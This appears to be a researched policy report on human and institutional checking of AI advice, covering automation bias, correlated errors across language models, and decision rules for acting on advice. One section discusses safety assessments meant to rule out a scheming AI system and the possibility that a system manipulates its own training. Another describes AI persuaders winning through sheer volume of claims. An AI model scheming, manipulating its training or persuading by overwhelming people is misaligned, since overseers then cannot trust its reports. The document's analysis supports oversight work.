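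Automation bias makes matters worse. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied it in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

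Participants with a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time. In 19.7 per cent of cases they rejected its answer and found the right one, and in 7.1 per cent they rejected it and were still wrong. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI system's answer "cognitive surrender".

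Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence. In the experiment that recorded confidence for each question, they were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. This contradicts the summary in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) that people rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The participants mostly seem not to have noticed the chatbot's errors, and if so, telling staff to speak up when they know an answer is wrong will not help much.

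Participants had reason to follow the chatbot. If its right answers kept raising accuracy by 25 points and its wrong ones kept lowering it by 15, access to it would improve average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. An advisor that is right 95 per cent of the time would raise accuracy by 23 points on average. But a reviewer has to catch the other 5 per cent, and people used to a good advisor may be badly prepared to do so. The experiment also took place in a laboratory, with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time and puzzles that many participants could solve alone. Experts who check real advice may do better, or worse if they couldn't answer the question themselves.

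People also become less willing to admit ignorance when given AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. They chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the size of the effect with a mostly reliable advisor is unknown. Losing this willingness is serious for a reviewer, because "I can't tell" is often the right verdict on an answer that nobody can check.

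### Why a long answer can win without being right

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) examines how well AI systems persuade people in 18,978 text conversations. Participants first said how far they agreed with a political position, then an AI system or a human tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. In a separate test, an AI system raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

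The AI systems' advantage over human debaters came from volume. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI system made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

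The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

These systems had instructions to persuade, unlike an honest advisor. The listeners were paid volunteers discussing politics, not specialists checking a technical report, and the shift in their opinions shrank from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months. But a decision to board a ship takes hours, not months, and an advisor that is honestly wrong can still produce a long, fluent answer with dozens of claims. Kenton and colleagues also found that long critiques swayed an AI judge whether or not they were right. A reader should therefore not treat the length or detail of an answer as a sign that it is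 correct.

### What helped people to catch errors

In one of the Wharton experiments, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also accepted more of its right answers, 92.2 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent, which suggests that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

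Putting these rates into the review arithmetic, with 5 per cent of the advisor's answers wrong, gives an error rate of 4.6 per cent among the answers the control group accepted and 3.2 per cent among those the motivated group accepted. The improvement leaves most of the errors in place. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it can't show which of the two caused the improvement.

An approval step with a very short deadline probably provides almost no check. With 30 seconds per question, participants who had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer rejected that answer and found the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time. Defense One quotes a former senior military official who describes growing pressure to find targets as a conflict goes on, and who thinks the tools may lack safeguards for users because the Pentagon is introducing them so quickly.

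How advice is presented also matters. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which interfaces reduced overreliance by making people think before accepting a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. Explanations from the AI increased trust in right and wrong suggestions alike. Links to sources worked better, making people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. This makes sense, since the same faulty system writes both the explanation and the answer, whereas a source gives the reader something else to look at.

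Hiding the AI's answer can make people less accurate when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, where it was wrong. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer. They showed no such sign of overreliance, but they scored 25 points lower than the first group on the questions the model got right. The two groups did not differ detectably on the questions it got wrong.

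Choosing the right reviewers may also help. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people who trust AI more are more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who enjoy working through problems resist them better. Organisations often assign the checking of AI output to the staff keenest on using it, which may be a mistake. Reviewers also need to keep practising without AI. In a study of Polish endoscopy centres that Shaw and Nave cite, doctors who had become used to AI assistance found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

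Immediate feedback is hard to give on grave questions, because nobody yet knows the right answer. A partial solution comes from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed them. An institution could do the same by planting errors in AI advice, which would both train its reviewers and measure the share of planted errors they catch. It would have to remove these errors before anyone acted on the advice, and keep adding new kinds so that reviewers don't just learn to recognise the old ones.

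## Combining several AI opinions that may share the same error

An institution that cannot check an AI advisor's answer directly can ask other advisors the same question. A second opinion is useful if the two systems tend to make mistakes on different questions. If both learned from the same texts or rely on the same faulty database, the second will often repeat the first one's mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

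### How many opinions ten opinions are worth

The correlation between two advisors' errors, *r*, measures how far the errors coincide. It is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always err on the same questions. If every pair among *n* advisors has the same correlation, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten advisors with r = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent advisors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

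If *n* estimates each have error variance *v*, and any two errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their sum is made up of *n* terms of size *v* and n(n − 1) terms of size *rv*. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). An average of *m* independent estimates has variance v/m, so the effective number of independent estimates is m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation | 3 opinions count as | 10 count as | 100 count as | Upper limit |
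|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The upper limit is 1/r, so a ministry that has ten similar opinions gains little by buying ninety more. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) also proves that if every pair of models is equally correlated, combining more models' answers does not necessarily drive the error probability to zero.

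The formula gives the precision of an average, such as the mean of ten estimates of the risk of an attack, but not the probability that all ten advisors are wrong at once. That probability matters most to an institution that acts because its advisors agree.

### One false assumption behind ten reports

Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for an event that disables several safeguards together. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency diesel generators, so having many of them gave little protection.

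If ten reports each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, all ten will be wrong about once in ten billion cases. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that they share a false assumption that makes every report wrong, all ten will be wrong in about 2 per cent of cases.

| Number of reports | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
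| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.0% |

Reports after the third barely reduce the risk. Making each report twice as reliable also helps little, but halving the probability that their shared assumption is false halves the risk.

The effective number of independent reports does not reflect the risk that all the reports are wrong together. In the example, the correlation between any two reports is only about 0.15, so ten reports count as 4.2 independent ones. Four independent reports with the same error rate would all be wrong about once in 5,000 cases, but the ten reports are all wrong once in 50, a hundred times as often.

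### Correct studies, wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues apply this reasoning to overall safety assessments of new AI systems, arguing that an assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the next system is not scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

In an invented example, a developer initially gives a 20 per cent chance that a system is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a harmless system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But the tests may all rely on the same theory. If that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and a scheming system would then pass every test, ten passes reduce the probability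 of scheming only to about 2.5 per cent. More papers based on the same theory could not bring it below 2.4 per cent.

Comparing papers two at a time can miss shared errors because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, groups of papers can depend on each other even when no pair does. Suppose there are 100 safety assessments, each based on ten papers. In 9 of them every paper is right, in 90 exactly one paper is wrong (each of the ten equally often), and in the last one all ten are wrong. Any given paper is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, and any two are both wrong 1 per cent of the time, as they would be if they were independent. Every pairwise correlation is zero, so the formula gives ten full opinions, yet all ten fail together once in 100 assessments instead of once in ten billion. Real papers are unlikely to follow so neat a pattern, but checking pairs alone could not rule it out.

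The correlations can also change suddenly. For example, many otherwise unrelated papers may assume that an AI system cannot manipulate its own training, and they would all be wrong about this at once if a system learned to do it. Similarly, before 2008, mortgage investors estimated how often home loans default together from years in which house prices mostly rose. When prices fell across the United States, loans in distant cities defaulted at the same time.

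Human research has shared assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because copies of one model have the same training, and because a safety assessment may draw on far more papers than people could compare. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### How often language models make the same mistake

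Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on the smaller leaderboard (33 per cent would be expected by chance) and 42 per cent on the larger (13 per cent by chance). Models from the same company shared more errors than others did. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and size.

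Two accurate models often agree by chance, so *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures their similarity as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A score of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. More capable models were more similar by this measure. Nine models then judged the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although on the multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

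Many of those models are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to pick which of two answers a trusted source had marked as better. The table shows their results alongside those of Kohli, whose nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Counts as |
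|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three leading models were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. At an error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56, one model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 questions and a second repeats about 48 of them. The second model therefore exposes about 32 of the mistakes, while an equally accurate independent model would expose about 74.

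Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence when they share the same errors. Kohli's nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on about one in eleven of these, whereas independent models would have been wrong about once in 10,000. Better ways of counting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel, even with access to the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

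Asking each model repeatedly does not expose shared mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 difficult science questions and gave the same wrong answer to ten of them, both with high confidence. The sample is tiny, and some apparent shared errors are faults in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer to one question because the question was flawed.

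Some evidence also favours panels. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers worked on problems separately. On one set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the answer most of them reached was correct 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.7 per cent for the most common answer among repeated attempts by a single model. Wrong answers to such problems can be almost any number, so models that err rarely give the same one.

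Liu also calculates a floor, the probability that all the models agree on one wrong answer, which no vote can detect. For *M* models it is the chance that all of them err, multiplied by s^M, where *s* is the chance that a model, when it errs, follows the shared misconception. If four models all err together on 8 per cent of questions and *s* is 0.8, the floor is about 3 per cent. In his tests the floor was 0 on the competition problems, 3 per cent on graduate-level science and 14 per cent on a general test with up to ten options per question.

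On a yes-or-no question, *s* is 1 because only one wrong answer is possible. Four systems asked whether a ship carries parts for nuclear weapons can all wrongly answer "yes" for unrelated reasons. If an officer asks each to name the suspicious item and its container, systems with unrelated errors will probably give different answers.

### Agencies that agree because they ask the same model

Governments rely partly on separate agencies to catch each other's mistakes. Yarhi-Milo's (2026) TIME opinion article *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* warns that AI may return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". According to the summary in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, she expects the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services to rely on the same underlying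 models and overlapping data. She calls the result synthetic consensus, agreement that looks independent but comes partly from these shared systems.

US agencies already share some AI systems. Fortune reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a chatbot built by the CIA. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform began with Google's Gemini and later added Grok and ChatGPT, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. Nobody has published a measurement of how often agencies' joint judgements go wrong because they rely on the same AI.

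An invented example shows why the effect could go unnoticed. Suppose four agencies assess the same claims, and each is independently wrong 10 per cent of the time, so all four are wrong together once in 10,000 cases. All four then start consulting the same model, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time. When the model is wrong, each agency's staff adopt its answer 73 per cent of the time, as participants did in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, and otherwise find the right answer. Each agency is now wrong less than 4 per cent of the time, so each can truthfully report that AI has improved its work. But all four are wrong together in 1.4 per cent of cases, about 140 times as often as before.

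The comparison makes the old arrangement look better than it was, because human agencies were never independent. The American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one informant, known as Curveball, who later admitted inventing it. Analysts have a procedure for catching this kind of error: they trace each report to its original source. With AI, they would also have to trace which model read the source and whether its summary had drawn on another agency's AI-written report.

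The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that too much confidence in an AI system could draw decision-makers towards its view, and that an analyst might hesitate to challenge it. Yarhi-Milo adds that a single number can hide disagreement. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama's advisers gave different estimates of the likelihood that he was there. She imagines an AI system merging them into 63.7 per cent, which would conceal why the advisers differed. She proposes an AI designed to challenge decision-makers by building the strongest competing explanation.

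### Which remedies make opinions more independent

Buying a model from another developer does little on its own to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), switching to a checking model from another family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the original judge. The gains came from pairing models that measurably erred on different items, such as one reluctant to accept claims and one quick to decide, though the study compared only six set-ups.

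In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while a vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3 per cent of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, all eleven did better than the three, at 71.3 per cent against 68. An advisor can be independent of the others simply because it is bad, so an institution has to measure both accuracy and overlap, on questions like its own whose answers it already knows.

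Giving one model several roles is even cheaper and seems to achieve less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned different problem-solving strategies to copies of one model to make their mistakes differ, but this did not work. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight answers agreed. On three standard tests, 13 to 22 per cent of these unanimous answers were wrong, and on a harder test 79 per cent were. An instruction to argue the opposite case changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts.

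Retrieving documents that contradicted the unanimous answer and asking again worked better, changing 14 to 26.5 per cent of wrong verdicts and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of correct ones. Suppose that 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and that counter-evidence overturns 20 per cent of the wrong answers and 4 per cent of the right ones. A reviewer would then have 62 overturned answers to examine, 27 of them originally wrong, but 107 errors would remain among the other answers. The method is a good way to choose which answers to examine, but it gives little reason to trust the rest.

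Evidence that does not depend on the shared assumption helps most. In the example of ten reports, replacing one with a physical inspection that is also wrong 10 per cent of the time but does not rely on the assumption cuts the chance that all ten are wrong from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A weapons inspector learns more here from opening one container than from any number of further readings of the manifest. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the US policy group SCSP, proposes that analysts compare the outputs of several models and treat them as data points instead of finished intelligence. That is sensible, provided the analysts also know which data the models share.

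Human estimates can provide the same kind of independence if people write them down before they see the AI's answer. Suppose ten AI forecasters have a correlation of 0.56, so that they count as only 1.7 independent opinions. Adding ten more such forecasters raises the figure by less than 0.1. Adding one person whose forecasts are as accurate as each AI's, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, raises it to 2.7. The evidence that people's errors are this independent is thin. By Kohli's measure, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 opinions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel, but he defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 annotators, which favours human annotators. Human experts also share training and fashions, and an analyst who has read AI summaries all week may no longer be independent of the AIs.

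A Bayesian belief network can show which pieces of evidence rely on the same source. Bowkis and colleagues mention these networks, which engineers have proposed for safety arguments. The analyst draws a box for each claim and an arrow to it from everything that could make it false. If ten papers rely on the same theory of agent behaviour, their ten boxes all have arrows from a single box, "the theory of agent behaviour is right", and the analyst has to give that box a probability. The analyst can then easily lower that probability from 98 to 90 per cent and see how much the conclusion changes.

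The map can include only dependencies that people have thought of, and they will disagree about the numbers. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose testing AI agents on sets of events known to be correlated, to see whether they combine the evidence properly. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check, and scoring these studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Analysts can add a box to the map for shared errors that nobody has identified. They will have to guess its probability, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that there are no such errors.

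## Deciding whether to act on the advice

Review, critics and second opinions make wrong advice less likely, but they rarely rule it out. The people in charge still have to decide whether to act on the advice, and the chance of error they can accept depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

### The highest acceptable chance of error

Let G be the gain from acting if the advice is right, L the loss from acting if it is wrong, and *p* the chance that it is wrong. Both G and L compare acting with not acting. On average, acting brings (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only when

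p < G / (G + L)

| Size of the loss | Highest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|
| Same as the gain | 50% |
| 10 times the gain | 9.1% |
| 100 times the gain | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times the gain | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times the gain | 0.0001% |

Here *p* is the chance of error in advice that has already passed review. In the earlier example of reviewers who caught 80 per cent of an advisor's errors, 1.1 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong. An institution could act on those answers if the loss were up to about 90 times the gain, but not if it were 1,000 times the gain, which would require an error rate below about 0.1 per cent. For advice on wars or newly designed organisms, testers have too few representative trials to show a rate that low.

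G has to include the harm that acting would prevent. If a vaccine would prevent 10,000 deaths, G is 10,000 lives, even though the country would be no better off than before the epidemic. Officials who count only the harm that acting might cause will reject advice they should follow.

### When to wait for another check

A further check takes time, and part of the gain may disappear in the meantime. Suppose a check catches a share *c* of errors and never rejects right advice, and the delay loses a share *d* of the gain. For an institution that would otherwise act at once, the check prevents an average loss of pcL but gives up an average gain of (1 − p)dG, so it is worth doing when the first amount is larger.

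Suppose the advice has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and a check would catch 80 per cent of errors. If the loss from wrong advice would be as large as the gain from correct advice, waiting for the check is better than acting at once only if the delay would reduce the gain by less than about 4 per cent. If the loss would be ten times the gain, waiting is better as long as the delay would reduce the gain by less than about 42 per cent. If the loss would be 100 times the gain, the institution shouldn't act either at once or after this check. Advice that passed the check would still have a 1.04 per cent chance of being wrong, just above the threshold for acting, so the institution needs a better check.

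In an epidemic, delay can remove most of the benefit of acting. If infections double every three days, they grow about fivefold in a week. When a recommended measure, such as cancelling large events for a fortnight, would do little harm if it proved unnecessary, officials should start it and check the advice while it runs.

When a measure has serious side effects, officials can sometimes prepare it and wait to use it. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu, the US government decided within weeks to make a vaccine for the whole population and to give it as soon as it was ready. More than 40 million people received it. The epidemic never came, and officials ended the campaign after some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disease, at a rate of about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. They could have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus began to spread,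 as some advisers suggested.

After a warning of nuclear attack, the value of waiting for confirmation depends on which of a country's own weapons would survive a strike. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Jack Shanahan writes in an Arms Control Association article that leaders may have only minutes to decide if they plan to launch before enemy missiles land, but days or weeks in other situations. A country whose submarines could still retaliate loses little by waiting. Shanahan warns that AI systems able to track submerged submarines could weaken leaders' confidence that those submarines would survive, making them less willing to wait.

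### Where the formula misleads

The formula gives poor guidance when L is the extinction of humanity. If people treat that loss as infinite, the formula rules out any action that has any chance of causing it. But doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, for example from a natural pandemic, so the formula rules that out too. People can then only compare the chance of extinction under each option. If L is finite but a trillion times G, the decision depends on whether *p* is above one in a trillion, which no test can show.

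The formula also assumes that later gains can make up for a loss. Suppose each decision brings a gain of 1 if the advice is right and a loss of 10,000 if it is wrong, with a 0.005 per cent chance of error. The threshold is about 0.01 per cent, so every decision passes. But over 1,000 such decisions, the chance of at least one loss is 4.9 per cent. If that loss is extinction, no later gains can make up for it. For irreversible losses, a government therefore needs a limit on the total risk over all its decisions. To keep the total below 0.1 per cent over 1,000 decisions, each may carry a risk of only about one in a million.

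Guessing *p* can also lead an official to underestimate the risk. Someone who thinks the chance of error is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent might settle on a figure in between, such as 0.1 per cent. For a single decision, the relevant number is the average of the two, about 0.5 per cent, which is five times as high.

Very small risk estimates deserve particular suspicion because the reasoning behind them may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about claims that particle accelerators are safe. Suppose an analysis puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk of disaster is 1 per cent if it is, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated figure.

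When the stakes are this high, officials can use the formula to reject advice that fails even with an optimistic *p*, but advice that passes does not give them enough reason to act.

### A procedure, and an invented decision

The following steps need no special technology:

1. Trace each claim in the advice to its source. Someone opens the document and marks any claim that it does not support.
2. Label what AI produced, including AI summaries among the sources, and keep the prompt and the version of the model.
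3. Get an estimate that does not depend on the AI, from people who write it down before they see the AI's answer.
4. Take the reversible step first.
5. Set in advance what would stop the action, and give someone the authority to stop it.
6. Record the outcome next to the confidence that the advisor stated.

Suppose a health ministry treats a million people a year for a parasitic disease with a 14-day course of pills, and an AI advisor recommends a single dose instead. If the advisor is right, more patients will complete their treatment and 1,000 fewer will die in the first year. If it is wrong, the dose will destroy the red blood cells of the one patient in 50 who has an inherited enzyme deficiency, and 20,000 people will die. Many patients die at home and the ministry counts deaths only once a year, so it would not notice the error until the annual count. Switching to the single dose would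 therefore save lives on average only if the chance that the advisor is wrong is below 1,000/21,000, or 4.8 per cent.

The advisor's stated confidence is 99 per cent. If that were accurate, acting at once would save 790 lives on average. But 8 of its last 100 recommendations on dosing were wrong. With *p* at 8 per cent, acting at once would result in a net loss of 680 lives on average.

Staff trace eleven of the recommendation's twelve claims to published trials. For the twelfth, that the deficiency is too rare to matter, the recommendation cites two reports, but one is labelled as an AI summary of the other. The claim therefore rests on a single survey, which covered another region. Three pharmacologists who have not seen the advisor's answer put the chance of serious harm at 3, 7 and 15 per cent, so the ministry keeps its figure of 8 per cent.

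The ministry then gives the single dose to 500 patients in ten hospitals that can test their blood after three days and give transfusions. If the dose is dangerous, about ten patients will have a severe reaction and perhaps one will die. One patient in 1,000 has a severe reaction even if the dose is safe, so the ministry decides beforehand to stop at the third case. This rule would stop a dangerous dose more than 99 per cent of the time and a safe one less than 2 per cent of the time.

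These figures apply only if the 500 patients resemble the rest of the country. The ministry allows a 10 per cent chance that they don't, perhaps because the deficiency is common in a region with none of the ten hospitals. The trial also takes three months, which gives up a quarter of the first year's gain.

| Choice | Average result in the first year |
|---|---|
| Switch everyone at once | 680 lives lost |
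| Keep the 14-day course | 0 |
| Run the trial, then switch if it passes | About 520 lives saved |

If the trial passes, the chance that the dose is dangerous falls from 8 to about 0.9 per cent, well below the threshold. The ministry should still begin the switch, with blood tests, in the region least like the ten hospitals, because any remaining error is most likely to appear there.

The trial is valuable because the harm appears within days. If the harm took years to appear, the ministry would have to expand much more slowly or keep the old treatment.

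The record of outcomes is incomplete because a ministry usually learns whether advice was right only if it follows the advice. If staff reject recommendations that look odd, the record will mostly show how the advisor does on those that look normal. Small trials of a few rejected recommendations would help fill this gap.

As AI becomes part of ordinary office software, almost every document will involve it, and readers will no longer learn anything from a label that just reads "AI-assisted". A more useful label would identify which passages are AI summaries, which documents they summarise, and who compared them with the originals.

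### What US rules require

US intelligence agencies already have a standard for tracing claims, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007. According to SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft*, it requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and identify which sources support which judgements. Analysts must also give the basis for their confidence, separate information from judgement and consider alternative explanations, and every agency has to evaluate its reports against these standards. The article argues that these evaluations worked because someone could ask the author to justify each judgement. An AI-written report may have the correct confidence phrases and structure but no record of which source supports which sentence. The public accounts of the Chinese ship do not make clear whether the directive applied to that report.

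The directive also defines its probability words. The highest, "almost certain", covers 95 to 99 per cent. An analyst who uses it can't tell a commander whether the chance of error is 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, yet the decision depends on that difference when the loss would be several hundred times the gain.

Until this year, a US rule also barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning to readers. The rule was in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. It apparently still applied when the report on the Chinese ship went out in the spring, though the word "solely" may have excluded a report that an analyst put together with AI. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance.

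The new memorandum requires agencies to test AI systems and make sure they are reliable. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It also orders a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, and a classified annex. The public text does not mention labelling AI output in reports, although the policy or the annex may.

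Rules that have appeared since the beginning of September deal with neighbouring subjects:

- Pentagon guidance on software took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it treats AI-written code as unverified input, and a person must approve AI-generated changes that affect security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.
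- The Department of Homeland Security has revised its AI directive, which also covers its intelligence staff. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department still may not arrest or search people, or deny them benefits, based solely on AI output. Human oversight is mandatory where the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. But the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including the bans, if the exception is lawful and the reasons are on record. Experts have objected to this power, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

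If the software rules were applied to intelligence reports, an analyst would have to treat the chatbot's claim about the cargo as unverified until somebody had reviewed it. No public rule issued by late October appears to require this. The military also has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets, according to CNN's sources cited in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Meanwhile, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes how the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency are reorganising to adopt AI faster.

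After the ship story appeared, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for investigations by inspectors general. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that their letter also covered a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated maps. The senators want standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, and human analysts have never been free of errors either. A realistic rule would require more checking where an error could do more harm. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposed bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors.

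### Nuclear commitments and the EU's AI Act

In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on one of the non-binding statements on human control of nuclear weapons mentioned earlier. It covers only the decision to use the weapons. In a broader UN working paper from 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The word "informing" would cover intelligence analysis, but the paper does not mention AI. According to the Arms Control Association's article, American officials put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

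Shanahan proposes that US leaders require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. He notes that AI output from non-nuclear work can also end up in nuclear planning without attribution. A president would therefore need the same disclosure for ordinary intelligence reports, since nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter in a crisis.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must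 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness is a weak safeguard, because people in Shaw and Nave's experiments mostly failed to notice the chatbot's errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, usually requiring two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

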